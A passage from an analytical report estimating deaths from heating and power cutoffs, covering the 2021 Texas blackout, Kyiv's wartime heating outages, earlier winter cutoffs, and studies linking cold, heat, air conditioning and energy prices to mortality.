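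Certified heat deaths made up 22% of excess deaths in France in 2003 and over 80% in British Columbia in 2021. If Texas officials certified a share in that range, Beryl's true heat toll was about 0.3 to 1 per 100,000. That would bring it closer to the rates for New York and Tokyo, whose confidence intervals extend to about 2 per 100,000.

The rate is much higher in nursing homes. If about 0.5% of residents die in a normal week, the 25% increase in deaths after Hurricane Irma would mean roughly 125 extra deaths per 100,000 residents in the first week.

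For the population as a whole, the recorded cases support a range of about 0.1 to 2 deaths per 100,000 people without power, for cuts of one day to about a week in ordinary summer heat. Heat waves killed about 14 people per 100,000 in British Columbia in 2021 and about 25 per 100,000 in France in 2003 even with the power on, so the range should not be applied to a blackout in a severe heat wave.

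## Deaths recorded when heating failed in winter

Texas provides the clearest evidence of how many people die when heating fails. A grid failure there in February 2021 left about two thirds of the state's people without power in hard frost, and by independent estimates 700 to 800 people died in a single week. Kyiv's heating cuts in the winter of 2025–26 lasted much longer and came in colder weather, but officials there recorded no deaths from them. Some of the difference is due to how the two places count deaths, and Kyiv's better preparation may explain some of the rest.

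### Two days without power in Texas

A winter storm, often called Uri, reached Texas on 13 February 2021 and brought temperatures below −12 °C to large parts of the state. Demand for heating rose sharply while gas wells, pipelines and power stations froze. The Texas grid has few connections to other states' grids, so it could import little electricity, and its operator began cutting customers off on the night of 14 February. More than half of Texan homes heat with electricity, and most of the others also lose their heating in a power cut.

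The operator had planned short power cuts that would rotate between neighbourhoods, but many homes that lost power stayed without it. The University of Houston's *The Winter Storm of 2021* (2021) describes a survey of 1,500 adults in the counties on the Texas grid. Between 14 and 20 February, 69% of them lost power, for an average of 42 hours. Their longest single outage averaged 31 hours, but for half of them it was 19 hours or less. Nearly half of all respondents lost running water, for an average of 52 hours. Only 18% left home, most often for a relative's house nearby.

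The state's final count was 246 deaths. The table gives the causes, as reported by Insurance Journal.

| Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Exposure to cold | 161 |
| Existing illness made worse, for example by missed dialysis | 25 |
| Road accidents | 22 |
| Carbon monoxide | 19 |
| Fire | 10 |
| Falls and similar injuries | 9 |

KHOU's *New report* (2022) splits the deaths from exposure into 158 from hypothermia and three from frostbite. Of them, 125 were people aged 60 or over. The full count covers deaths in 77 counties between 11 February and 4 June, according to the reporter Patrick Svitek.

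Lost heating didn't cause all of the deaths from cold. KUT (2021), an Austin radio station, reviewed the Travis County medical examiner's records and found 17 people who had or may have had hypothermia. Thirteen were over 60, and at least four were homeless. But some people clearly froze indoors. The Texas Tribune (2021) reported that firefighters in Abilene found a 60-year-old man dead after three days without power, in a home that felt as cold as outside.

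### The deaths missing from the Texas count

The state health department's report, Texas DSHS (2021), includes a death only if a medical certifier has verified its link to the storm. It therefore leaves out people who died because their house was cold if the certifier did not know about the cold.

BuzzFeed News (2021) estimated excess deaths in Texas by fitting a model to weekly deaths from 2015 to 2019, allowing for the season and long-term growth, and using it to predict deaths in early 2021. The analysis excluded deaths from COVID-19, which were falling at the time. In the week ending 20 February, 702 more people died than the model predicted, with an interval of 426 to 978. Texas would normally have had roughly 4,000 deaths that week, so the increase was about a sixth.

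In December 2021, with more complete data, BuzzFeed News raised its estimate to 755 deaths (479 to 1,031). HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022) reports a later estimate of 814 by the economist Ariel Karlinsky, who had advised on the first analysis. These two estimates and the original are well within each other's margins of error. The state replied that such estimates are a statistical exercise, whereas its own number is a count.

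The certified deaths from cold exposure equal 23% of the 702, almost the same share as for heat in France in August 2003. BuzzFeed News found that deaths from heart disease in Texas rose by more than 200 in the storm week, and that deaths from diabetes also jumped. Emergency departments saw no clear surge in heart patients. Many people evidently died at home, either because they didn't call for help or because help came too late.

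On 15 February, an 80-year-old man near Houston drove to his dialysis clinic, found it closed because it had no power, and went back to his mobile home, where the power was also out. He and his wife huddled by an electric heater that ran on a generator, but they couldn't get warm. He shivered through the night in two sweaters under blankets and died at about five in the morning. His death certificate lists cardiovascular disease. The county's chief medical examiner later said that he would have counted the man as a storm victim if his investigators had known about the cold. After a reporter contacted the medical examiner in another county, the examiner reclassified the death of an 89-year-old woman whose oxygen supply had failed for 18 hours.

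Only about a dozen of the 254 counties in Texas have a medical examiner's office. In the others, elected officials who need no medical training confirm the cause of death, and the county must pay for each autopsy it requests. As a result, many deaths were not thoroughly investigated.

The estimate of 702 could be too low. It covers one week, whereas pneumonia deaths from a cold spell peak almost two weeks later. The model's baseline also included a normal number of influenza deaths, although there was hardly any influenza in early 2021. If some COVID-19 deaths that week were not recorded as such, they would inflate the estimate, but they would not produce a sudden peak in a month when the epidemic was shrinking.

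### Was it the cold or the outage?

The storm also hit Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Oklahoma, which had shorter and less widespread power cuts. None of them had a similar jump in deaths. Karlinsky concludes that most of the deaths in Texas probably came from the loss of power rather than the weather.

The comparison with any one state is weaker than it looks. The Texan excess equals about 2.4 deaths per 100,000 residents. At that rate, Arkansas, with about three million people, would have had some 73 extra deaths, which is probably within the margin of error for a state that size. BuzzFeed's reporters acknowledge that their models perform better in populous states. But the five neighbours together have about 17 million people and would have had around 400 extra deaths at the Texan rate. Part of an increase that large might go unnoticed across five separate charts, but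 probably not all of it.

The neighbouring states differ from Texas in more than their electricity supply, which is harder to account for. Oklahoma and Arkansas have colder winters, so more of their residents own heavy coats and live in homes built for frost. Some of them would have survived blackout conditions that killed people in Texas. The comparison shows that cold weather killed few people in those states while the heating worked. It doesn't show how many of the 702 died because their homes were cold and how many died because clinics closed, oxygen machines stopped or ambulances could not get through.

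A rough comparison with other blackouts suggests that cold contributed to the deaths in Texas in 2021. About 69% of the state's roughly 29 million people lost power, or about 20 million, so 702 deaths is about 3.5 per 100,000 people affected, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9. There were about 0.3 excess deaths per 100,000 people in Spain's 2025 blackout, which happened in mild weather, and 1.1 in New York's in August 2003. The Texan outages lasted longer, which would also have increased deaths from failed medical care, but it is hard to see how that alone could explain a rate more than ten times Spain's.

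The figure of 20 million is approximate. The survey left out counties on other grids, which kept most of their power. Excluding them from the calculation too gives about 18 million people without power and a rate of 3.8.

### Texas nursing homes

Two studies covered nursing homes, where residents are old and ill but have staff to look after them. *Association of Texas Nursing Home Non-COVID-19 Mortality Following Winter Storm Uri* (Frochen, Saliba and Dobalian, 2025) compared deaths in Texan homes with those in every other state. Deaths from causes other than COVID-19 rose by 20% in Texas in the first seven days of the storm. Fewer residents had been dying in Texan homes than in homes elsewhere, and the gap narrowed by 19%.

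If about 0.5% of residents die in a normal week, the 20% rise in Texas means about 100 extra deaths per 100,000 residents, close to the 125 for Florida homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma. But the Texan figure includes homes that never lost power, and icy roads left all the Texan homes short of staff.

In *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents*, Downer, Holland and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of the outages. They followed 45,439 long-stay residents in 1,174 Texan homes, 231 of which had told the state they lost power or water. For those homes and for the rest, they compared weekly deaths in the four weeks before the storm with those in the second to fifth weeks after it. Any change shared by both groups, such as the arrival of COVID-19 vaccines, should cancel out when the two are compared.

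The weekly death rate fell by 0.28 percentage points in homes without an outage and by 0.15 points in homes with one. The difference of 0.13 points (interval 0.03 to 0.23) is the estimated effect of the outages. Over four weeks, this amounts to about 44 additional deaths among the 8,521 residents of the affected homes. The estimated effect was 0.60 points a week (0.04 to 1.16) in homes that lost both power and water, and was not statistically significant in homes that lost only one.

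Downer and colleagues left out the storm week and the week after it, so they missed any residents who died in the cold building. Their result concerns later deaths, perhaps from pneumonia or from infections that spread when staff couldn't wash residents properly. The estimate also depends on the assumption that vaccines would have reduced deaths equally in both groups, which the researchers couldn't check because they had no data on COVID-19. The homes didn't report how long their outages lasted, so a home that lost power for an hour counts the same as one that lost it for three days.

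Most of the people who died in Texas did not live in nursing homes. The state's nursing homes had perhaps 80,000 residents, so a 20% rise in deaths among them would be about 80 more deaths, or little more than a tenth of the estimated excess deaths.

### Carbon monoxide and fire

Some people die of carbon monoxide poisoning while trying to keep warm. The gas forms when fuel burns with too little air. It has no colour or smell, and it binds to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, over 200 times as strongly as oxygen does. The first symptoms are headache, nausea and drowsiness, which a cold, tired person may attribute to something else. People who fall asleep in a room where the gas is building up may die without waking. Healthy adults and children are at risk as well as the old, and the gas often poisons a whole household at once.

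In the Houston survey, 26% of the people who stayed at home without power used a gas oven or cooktop for heat. Some used equipment meant for outdoors, which was a further danger. Inside their homes, 8% used a grill or smoker and 5% used an outdoor propane heater. If the 8% applies to everyone who stayed at home, more than a million Texans were in a home where a grill or smoker was burning. Others ran generators or car engines in garages.

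*Mortality Surveillance During Winter Storm Uri, United States* (Hanchey, Jiva and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1,400 Texans needed treatment for carbon monoxide poisoning and 19 died. Most people who risked poisoning therefore survived, but they took that risk for only a night or two. In a cutoff of several weeks, a household might take it every night.

The state counted ten people killed by fires. Three of them appear to have died from smoke in one house in Austin. People without heating light candles and fireplaces, burn furniture and leave stoves on overnight. Many homes also had no running water to put out a small fire.

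Certified counts probably miss fewer deaths from carbon monoxide and fire than from heart attacks in the cold, because a blood test can detect the gas and a fire leaves obvious evidence. Counting these deaths still takes time. Hanchey and colleagues searched news reports from nine states up to 2 March and found ten carbon monoxide deaths, about half the number that Texas alone later confirmed.

### Kyiv in the winter of 2025–26

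Russia had attacked Ukraine's energy system every winter since 2022, but the strikes that began in October 2025 did the most damage to Kyiv's heating. A strike on 9 January 2026 cut off district heating to about 6,000 apartment blocks, roughly half the city's total. Repair crews restored heating to most blocks within days, but some lost it again in later attacks. A strike on the Darnytska heating plant in early February left more than a thousand blocks without heat for weeks. Outdoor temperatures fell as low as −25 °C, and some flats cooled to 3 °C.

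Kyiv's city administration said on 6 March that its services had recorded no deaths from heating or power outages, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Kyiv reports zero deaths from winter outages* (2026). It also reported isolated deaths from hypothermia outdoors, mainly among homeless people. The deaths of an 82-year-old man and an 88-year-old woman had caused public concern. City and regional authorities said forensic examinations had found chronic cardiovascular disease and not hypothermia.

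That finding doesn't settle whether cold killed them, because examiners would expect to find chronic heart disease in someone whose heart failed under the strain of a cold room, as they did in the Texan dialysis patient. A volunteer who visited old people in freezing flats told the newspaper that cold could have caused some deaths recorded as stroke or respiratory failure. Michele Heisler, medical director of the American group Physicians for Human Rights, agreed that this can happen. She said the risk peaks five to six days after severe cold and can last about three weeks.

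The zero still provides some information. Texas certified 158 hypothermia deaths among 20 million people without power, or 0.8 per 100,000. At that rate, Kyiv would have had about 12 such deaths if half of its roughly three million residents lost their heating. If the city's examiners looked for hypothermia as carefully as those in Texas did, few people can have frozen to death in Kyiv's flats.

### Why Kyiv's excess deaths are hard to see

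Nobody appears to have published an estimate of excess deaths in Kyiv for that winter. Even if cold homes killed many people, the deaths might not be visible in such an estimate. Perhaps 100 people die in Kyiv on an ordinary winter day, or 9,000 over three months. If the outages had killed 3.5 people per 100,000, as in Texas, they would have added about 105 deaths, or just over 1%. A total of 9,000 can vary by almost 200 in either direction by chance alone. The Texan deaths stood out because they all occurred within a week.

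The war makes the baseline even less certain. Kyiv's mayor, Vitali Klitschko, said that 600,000 people left the city in January 2026. If many of them were old or ill, their departure alone would have reduced deaths in Kyiv, and some deaths caused by the cold would have occurred elsewhere. Meanwhile, refugees from the front had moved in. These population changes could hide several hundred extra deaths.

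There are also good reasons to think the true rate was lower than in Texas, at least per day without heating. Kyiv's residents own winter clothes and had been through three winters of power cuts. Many had bought batteries, power banks, camping stoves and sleeping bags. Electricity usually came back for a few hours a day, long enough to run a heater or charge an electric blanket. Some families put up tents in their bedrooms, and those with gas cookers heated bricks on them. The emergency services set up heated tents where people could get warm, eat and charge their phones.

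Old people on upper floors benefited least from the heated tents. Without a lift they couldn't reach them, and a volunteer described some who were effectively trapped in their flats, unable to fetch medicine or food. Social workers and volunteers had more people to visit than they could manage.

### Kyiv's outages from autumn 2026

Early in the next heating season, on 3 November 2026, Kyiv's energy infrastructure came under its largest attack so far, according to Doluda's *Kyiv is not ready for this* (2026). Residents feared for the sewage system and food supplies as well as the heating. In Ukrainka, a town south of the capital, thousands of people still had no central heating in late November, and TSN's *Місто замерзає* (2026) reported flats at 11 °C with mould on the walls.

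Harasym (2026), in *A 20-kilogram scooter on the 12th floor*, analysed 170 Kyiv residents' answers to an open survey. Power, water and heating often failed at different times, so a flat might have electricity but no water or working lift. Power sometimes returned briefly and then went off again for 12 hours or more. Readers chose whether to answer, so the survey is unlikely to include people who were too frail to cope.

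On 1 December, another attack disrupted electricity, heat and water. Eleven city hospitals switched to their own generators, boilers and wells, according to UA.News' *Kyiv is experiencing widespread power, water, and heating outages* (2026). UNN's *В Киеве стабилизировали ситуацию с отоплением и водой, но с электричеством сложнее* (2026) reported that heating and water were back to normal the next day, but electricity was still short and five districts kept warming points open.

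In UA.News' *DTEK Explains the Increase in Power Outages in Kyiv* (2026), the grid company said that power cuts had grown longer partly because the cold had sharply raised consumption, making it impossible to supply everyone at once. Demand had also contributed to the Texan failure. Outages therefore tend to be longest on the days when homes cool fastest, so a calculation that uses average winter temperatures would underestimate the danger.

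By early December, forecasts suggested the winter could be the hardest of the war, according to Meduza's *Every winter, Russia tries to freeze Kyiv into submission* (2026). No estimate of deaths from that season's outages seems to have appeared yet.

### Other winter cutoffs

In January 1998, freezing rain brought down power lines across eastern Canada. Roughly four million Canadians lost power, some for more than a month. The usual count is about 28 deaths in Canada, from hypothermia, carbon monoxide, fire, falling ice and other causes. That is about 0.7 per 100,000 people without power, compared with 1.2 in Texas by the official count. Temperatures stayed close to freezing while the ice built up, then dropped well below it.

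Many rural Quebec homes had wood stoves. Hundreds of thousands of people moved in with friends or relatives, and others went to public shelters. The army sent thousands of soldiers, some of whom went door to door looking for people who needed help. The low death count probably reflects these advantages, but it also leaves out heart deaths that were not attributed to the disaster, the kind that made up much of the excess in Texas.

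A dispute between Russia and Ukraine stopped gas supplies to south-eastern Europe for about two weeks in January 2009. Bulgaria, Serbia and Bosnia were among the worst affected, and tens of thousands of homes in Sarajevo lost their heating. Newspapers reported that at least eleven people froze to death in Europe in one week of the cutoff, but most of these deaths were in Poland, where gas supplies to homes largely continued. Electricity stayed on in the Balkans, so households could use electric heaters, and many district heating plants switched to oil. No excess-death study of the cutoff seems to exist, so it may have caused deaths that nobody counted.

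Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova, lost its Russian gas on 1 January 2025. Apartment blocks had no central heating or hot water for a month. After the region's power station switched to coal, residents also had power cuts of several hours a day. The month was mild for the season. Local officials reported a few deaths from carbon monoxide after people returned to using wood stoves. About 500 of the region's perhaps 400,000 people die in an ordinary January, so a 5% rise would be only 25 deaths, which could occur by chance.

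An ice storm in late January 2026 cut power to about a million homes and businesses in the southern United States, mainly in Tennessee, Mississippi and Louisiana. Some customers waited more than a week for repairs. The press counted around a hundred deaths across the country, but this total can't be used to calculate a death rate for the outages because it includes road accidents, people who collapsed while shovelling snow and people who froze outdoors in cities that never lost power.

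### Duration, clothing and backup heat

The table gives death rates for the three cutoffs with a usable count. For Texas and Canada, the rates are based on the assumption that everyone who died was among the people without power.

| Cutoff | Time without heating | Deaths counted | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2021 | About two days | Excess deaths in one week | 3.5 |
| Texas, 2021 | About two days | Certified deaths, all causes | 1.2 |
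| Canada, 1998 | Days to more than a month | Certified deaths, all causes | 0.7 |
| Kyiv, 2025–26 | Days to weeks, with breaks | Official deaths from outages | 0 |

Death rates were lower in the longer cutoffs. This is partly because only Texas has an estimate of excess deaths, but the certified counts follow the same order. A cutoff's length evidently matters less than how cold homes become and whether people can get warm again while the heating is off. Most of the excess deaths in Texas occurred within six days of the first power cuts, so households with no plan for the first two nights were already in danger.

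Clothing helps more against hypothermia than against heart attacks. Hanchey and colleagues suggest that people in states with mild winters were less likely to dress for the cold. A coat and blankets can keep a healthy adult from freezing in an unheated Texan house, but they don't warm the face or the air a person breathes, and frail people produce less heat for the clothes to keep in. The dialysis patient near Houston had sweaters and blankets. This may be why a city like Kyiv, where people have warm clothes, could have almost no hypothermia indoors and still have an unknown number of deaths from heart and lung disease.

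Backup heat protects people if it is strong enough, the fuel lasts and the smoke is vented outside. One dialysis patient had a heater that was too weak for the cold. A Dallas family had a fireplace but quickly ran out of firewood, and the 92-year-old mother died while the power was still off. Only 11% of the Texans surveyed had bought extra wood before the storm, and 6% had bought a generator.

In all these cases, people could also get warmth another way. The Balkans kept their electricity in 2009, and Kyiv's power came back for part of most days. Canadians could drive to a town with working heating, and Texas had power and milder weather again within a week. No recorded case gives a death rate for a large population that lost electricity, gas and piped heat together for several weeks of hard frost.

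## Comparisons across climates, energy prices and access to air conditioning

Deaths in a disaster have several causes at once. In Texas, cold rooms, closed clinics and failed oxygen machines all contributed, and no study has fully separated their effects. Researchers have therefore also studied places where heating or cooling varied for ordinary reasons, such as climate, changing gas prices or the spread of air conditioning. Hospitals, water and telephones mostly kept working in these cases, so indoor temperature probably explains more of the difference in deaths, but almost nobody lost heating or cooling completely.

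### Why cold accounts for more deaths than heat

In *Mortality risk attributable to high and low ambient temperature* (2015), Gasparrini, Guo and colleagues analysed 74 million deaths in 384 places in 13 countries between 1985 and 2012. For each place, they estimated how the risk of death varied with temperature, including effects up to 21 days later. They attributed 7.29% of all deaths to cold and 0.42% to heat, a ratio of about 17 to one.

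Later studies also find more deaths from cold than from heat, but at a lower ratio. Masselot, Mistry and colleagues (2023), in *Excess mortality attributed to heat and cold*, estimated 203,620 deaths a year from cold and 20,173 from heat in 854 European cities. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2021) estimated about 4.6 million deaths a year from cold and 490,000 from heat worldwide, although they extrapolated to large regions with few data, including most of Africa.

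The imbalance arises mainly because so many days count as cold. In these studies, a cold day is any day below the minimum-mortality temperature, which is quite high. In the typical location that Gasparrini and colleagues studied, 81% of days were below it, as were 90% in the United Kingdom. A mild day in April therefore counts as cold. The table divides the deaths by type of day, where "extreme" means the coldest or hottest 2.5% of days in each place. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two.

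| Type of day | Share of days | Share of all deaths attributed to it | Deaths added by one such day, relative to a normal day's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme cold | 2.5% | 0.63% | 25% |
| Moderate cold | about 78% | 6.66% | 8% |
| Moderate heat | about 17% | 0.19% | 1% |
| Extreme heat | 2.5% | 0.23% | 9% |

Moderately cold days account for more than 85% of the deaths attributed to temperature. Each one adds few deaths, but there are more than 280 such days in a year.

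### The English figures

In English statistics, estimates of deaths from cold depend heavily on how cold is defined. Lo, Mitchell and Gasparrini (2024), in *Compound mortality impacts from extreme temperatures and the COVID-19 pandemic*, counted every day below the minimum-mortality temperature as cold. They attributed 128,533 deaths in England and Wales to cold from 2020 to 2022, or about 43,000 a year, and 8,481 to heat.

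*Climate-related mortality, England and Wales* (2026), from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), counts deaths from only the coldest and hottest 2.5% of days. It attributes 138,944 deaths in England to the coldest days and 40,063 to the hottest between 1988 and 2025. Including Wales, cold deaths come to about 3,900 a year, less than a tenth of the other estimate. With this method, the ratio of cold to heat deaths in England is about 3.5 to one instead of 15 to one, and the ONS notes that the gap has been narrowing.

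The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) counts only cold episodes, which it defines as two or more days in a row with an average temperature below 2 °C in a region. UKHSA's *Cold mortality monitoring report* (2026) estimates 2,200 cold deaths in England in the winter of 2025–26, with an interval of 1,627 to 2,759, across five cold episodes that lasted 18 days in total. UKHSA links 1,563 of these deaths to a single nine-day episode in early January and gives circulatory disease as the most common cause.

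Heat killed more people than that in the following summer, the hottest in the UK since records began in 1884. Anews' *Heat-associated deaths in England reach record high in 2026, official figures show* (2026) gives UKHSA's estimate as 5,258. These figures don't show that heat has overtaken cold in England, because the agency's cold figure leaves out every day above 2 °C and its heat figure uses a different method. Barnes, Masselot and colleagues (2026), in *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe*, estimated 50,391 heat deaths that same summer in the 854 European cities that Masselot and colleagues had studied. That is two and a half times the earlier yearly average for heat and a quarter of the average for cold.

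### How much of the winter excess is due to cold?

Some deaths that the curves attribute to cold are due to winter infections. In an earlier *Cold mortality monitoring report* (2026), UKHSA tried to separate these from deaths caused directly by cold in the winter of 2024–25. It estimated 2,544 deaths in total, 1,448 directly from cold and 1,095 through influenza. Only 211 had influenza or pneumonia as the underlying cause on the death certificate, so counting from certificates alone would have missed most of influenza's contribution.

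Cold weather can help influenza spread, so these 1,095 deaths may be related to temperature. But while a well-heated flat protects its occupant's heart and lungs from cold air, it doesn't prevent them from catching flu from a visitor.

Kinney and colleagues (2015) questioned whether cold causes most of the excess deaths in winter. They compared 36 American and three French cities and found that the winter rise in deaths was no smaller in warm cities than in cold ones. They also showed that a model that controls poorly for season can attribute too many deaths to cold. Gasparrini and colleagues did control for season and got similar results when they varied their assumptions, so the dispute is more about how large the effect of cold is than whether it exists. Estimates of deaths from moderate cold are the most doubtful, because small errors in the seasonal adjustment add up over many days.

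### Why the ratio cannot predict the effect of a cutoff

The curves describe people with working heating and, in places like Phoenix, working air conditioning. An energy cutoff would increase deaths most where heating or air conditioning had kept the curve flat. The ratios of 17 to one and 3.5 to one do not show how large that increase would be.

Moderate cold is also more dangerous without heating. When it is 8 °C outside, an unheated English home might settle at 10 or 12 °C, well below the WHO's guideline of 18 °C. England has several months of such weather. Few people would freeze to death, but an older person could spend the whole winter at temperatures that raised volunteers' blood pressure within hours.

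### Warm homes in cold countries

The coldest countries generally don't have the highest share of deaths from cold, which suggests that outdoor cold is not the main danger. Gasparrini and colleagues attributed 4.5% of deaths to cold in Canada, where the cities studied averaged 6.5 °C, but 9.4% in Italy and 9.8% in Japan, where they averaged about 15 °C. Differences between countries accounted for much more of the variation in the curves relating temperature to deaths than average temperature did.

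The Eurowinter study (1997) examined why cold weather raises deaths more in some European regions than in others. It combined death records for people aged 50 to 59 and 65 to 74 with surveys of how people heated their homes and dressed. For every degree the outdoor temperature fell below 18 °C, deaths rose by 2.15% in Athens but only 0.27% in southern Finland.

Finland's larger drops in temperature do not cancel the difference in these examples. Compared with an 18 °C day, the slopes imply about 17% more deaths on a 10 °C day in Athens and about 6% more on a −5 °C day in southern Finland.

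In the surveys, at the same outdoor temperature of 7 °C, living rooms averaged 19.2 °C in Athens and 21.7 °C in southern Finland, and 13% of Athenians wore a hat outdoors compared with 72% of Finns. Across the regions, cold-related mortality was higher where living rooms were cooler, fewer people heated their bedrooms, and people outdoors dressed less warmly or stood still and shivered.

A difference of 2.5 °C in living-room temperature seems too small to explain an eightfold difference in how much deaths rise per degree of cold. Clothing and unheated bedrooms may matter as much. The study cannot separate these effects, because people in regions with warmer rooms also wore hats more often. The link with protective measures was clear only for respiratory deaths and deaths from all causes, not for deaths from heart disease or stroke considered separately.

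In the most extreme test, *Cold related mortalities and protection against cold in Yakutsk, eastern Siberia*, Donaldson, Ermakov and colleagues (1998) studied deaths in the same two age groups within 400 km of Yakutsk between 1989 and 1995, and interviewed 1,002 people about their clothing and indoor temperatures. *Associations between air temperature and cardio-respiratory mortality in the urban area*, a study of Beijing, cites their main result that deaths from ischaemic heart disease did not increase as the temperature fell from 10.2 °C to −48.2 °C. Only respiratory deaths rose. Donaldson and colleagues concluded that people had protected themselves by wearing very warm clothing and by staying in warm housing when the cold was extreme.

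Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan, shows a similar pattern. *No association between temperature and deaths from cardiovascular and cerebrovascular diseases* reports that central heating kept most flats there between 20 and 24 °C, and that deaths from heart disease and stroke did not rise in colder weather. The researchers warned against applying these findings to the country's poorer rural areas.

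Even though the North East is England's coldest region, UKHSA found no measurable cold mortality there in either of the last two winters. It does not know whether this reflects better adaptation to cold or too few deaths to detect an effect.

The pattern has exceptions. Tallinn and Riga are cold cities with a lot of district heating, yet *Mortality Related to Cold Temperatures in Two Capitals of the Baltics* attributes 7.4% and 8.3% of their deaths to cold. Ivanova and Potapov report that exposure to cold killed 1,339 people in Yakutia, the Siberian region around Yakutsk, between 2011 and 2019, more than road accidents did. That is about 15 deaths per 100,000 people a year in a region of just under a million.

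The low mortality in the Yakutsk study depended on the heating never failing for long. Some people adapt to cold through habits and clothing, which they would keep in a cutoff, but the body cannot adapt to an unheated flat in a Siberian January. The results from Athens suggest a different weakness in mild climates, where homes would stay warmer in a cutoff but people have less protective clothing and are not used to wearing it.

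### Air conditioning and the decline in heat deaths

The spread of air conditioning in the United States is the closest thing to the reverse of an energy cutoff. About 12% of American homes had air conditioning in 1960, and well over 80% had it by 2004. In *Adapting to Climate Change*, Barreca, Clay and colleagues (2016) used monthly deaths from 1900 to 2004 to compare each state in the same calendar month across years with more or fewer hot days. They then checked whether hot days became less deadly as air conditioning spread in that state.

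In the United States, days averaging above about 27 °C became 75% less deadly over the twentieth century, with almost all of the decline after 1960. Barreca and colleagues concluded that home air conditioning explained essentially all of it. They also tested the spread of electricity and the number of doctors, and found that neither had a similar effect.

However, households bought air conditioners as they became richer, and richer households also had better medical care, better housing and fewer outdoor jobs. If these changes happened fastest in the states where air conditioning spread fastest, the analysis would overstate how much air conditioning reduced deaths.

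Sera, Hashizume and colleagues (2020), in *Air Conditioning and Heat-related Mortality*, found that air conditioning had a much smaller effect in 311 locations in Canada, Japan, Spain and the United States between 1972 and 2009. The share of deaths due to heat fell in all four countries.

| Country | Share of deaths due to heat, start of period | End of period | Part of the decline explained by air conditioning |
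|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1.40% | 0.80% | 16.7% |
| Japan | 3.57% | 1.10% | 20.0% |
| Spain | 3.54% | 2.78% | 14.3% |
| United States | 1.70% | 0.53% | 16.7% |

One reason for the gap may be that many American homes already had air conditioning in 1972. Another may be that air conditioning ownership rose steadily while general health steadily improved, so a statistical model can easily assign the effect of one to the other. Heat deaths can also fall for reasons other than air conditioning. After 2003, the risk of death on hot days fell in Paris, where few homes had air conditioning. *Changes in the Effect of Heat on Mortality* (de' Donato, Leone and colleagues, 2015) found a similar fall in Rome and in Athens, which had no heat plan, but not in the other six cities studied.

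The two estimates imply very different effects from a blackout. If air conditioning accounts for the entire 75% decline, losing it would make hot days four times as deadly. If it accounts for a sixth of the decline since 1972, the American share would rise only from 0.53% to about 0.73%, an increase of a little over a third. The second figure is certainly too low for a total loss of cooling, because it ignores the protection from air conditioners people already had in 1972.

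Even the fourfold increase could be an underestimate. Americans in the 1950s were used to the heat and lived in homes built to let air through. Many now live in sealed houses in places like Phoenix, which grew large only after air conditioning arrived. The population is also older. Blackout simulations that use historical curves relating temperature to deaths could be too low for the same reasons.

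### Gas prices and winter deaths in the United States

Higher prices make people heat less, and prices can change for reasons unrelated to anyone's health. *The Mortality Effects of Winter Heating Prices* (Chirakijja, Jayachandran and Ong, 2024) uses such changes to compare American counties that heat mainly with gas with those that heat mainly with electricity. When the national price of gas falls relative to electricity, heating becomes cheaper in the gas-heated counties, so winter deaths should fall more there than in the electrically heated ones.

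Chirakijja and colleagues estimated that a 42% fall in the price of gas in the United States in the late 2000s, mostly due to the shale gas boom, prevented 12,500 deaths a year, or about half a percent of all deaths in the country. Most of the prevented deaths were from heart and lung disease, as expected from the physiology, and the effect appeared to be largest in poor areas.

The design accounts well for anything that affects the whole country, such as a bad influenza season, and for permanent differences between counties. The estimate would be biased if something else affecting deaths changed in gas-heated counties during the same winters. For example, the recession that began in late 2007 may not have hit gas-heated and other counties equally.

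The study measures the effect of heating prices, which differs slightly from the effect of warmth. A family with a lower gas bill has more money for food and medicine, so some of the 12,500 may have survived for reasons other than a warmer room.

### Two explanations for the same years in Japan

After the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its nuclear power stations. Electricity became scarcer and more expensive, and consumption fell. One group of economists has linked this fall to deaths mainly in winter, and another has linked it to deaths mainly in summer.

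*The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) compares regions where electricity prices rose by different amounts, up to 38%. Prices rose more where power companies had relied more on nuclear energy, because those companies had to buy more imported fuel. Where electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather. An earlier version of the paper estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with 28% of the population, or roughly one death per 100,000 people a year.

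*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) studied the Japanese government's campaigns to save electricity. The government set targets that varied by region and year, with cuts of up to 15%, and encouraged people to set their air conditioners to 28 °C. The paper found that deaths rose where the targets were higher, particularly on extremely hot days. It attributed most of the increase in deaths to people using less air conditioning, and most of the electricity savings to the government's appeals rather than to prices.

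These two explanations are hard to separate because the regions that lost the most nuclear power tended to have both the largest price rises and the strictest targets. Each study's estimate may therefore include some of the effect that the other estimates, so the two shouldn't be added together. The earthquake and tsunami could also have affected health in the north-east for years.

Japanese households faced no penalty for ignoring the power-saving targets, but some older people evidently turned off their cooling during dangerous heat because the government had asked them to save power. In a long energy crisis with rationing, similar appeals might cause deaths among people whose power is still on.

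### Europe's expensive winter

Gas and electricity prices rose sharply in Europe after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. *The Economist* (2023) modelled weekly deaths in 28 European countries and estimated that, because of high prices, 68,000 more people died in the winter of 2022–23 than would have died at 2020 prices. That is about 13 deaths per 100,000 people in a population of a little over 500 million. Each increase of about €0.10 per kilowatt-hour was associated with around 2.2% more deaths.

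This is the weakest of the price estimates. It compares whole countries, which differ in many ways besides electricity prices. There was also an early influenza wave that winter, and people were still dying from COVID-19. The model included adjustments for such things, but an error of one or two percentage points in expected deaths would be enough to produce or erase most of the effect. Governments also capped prices and sent money to households, so the listed price often differed from what a poor family paid.

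In England, UKHSA found that deaths rose more steeply with cold in five recent winters, including 2022–23, than in the five winters before 2018–19. Expensive heating could have contributed, but so could an ageing population, the after-effects of the pandemic or worse influenza seasons. The agency urges caution about the trend.

### From less heating to none

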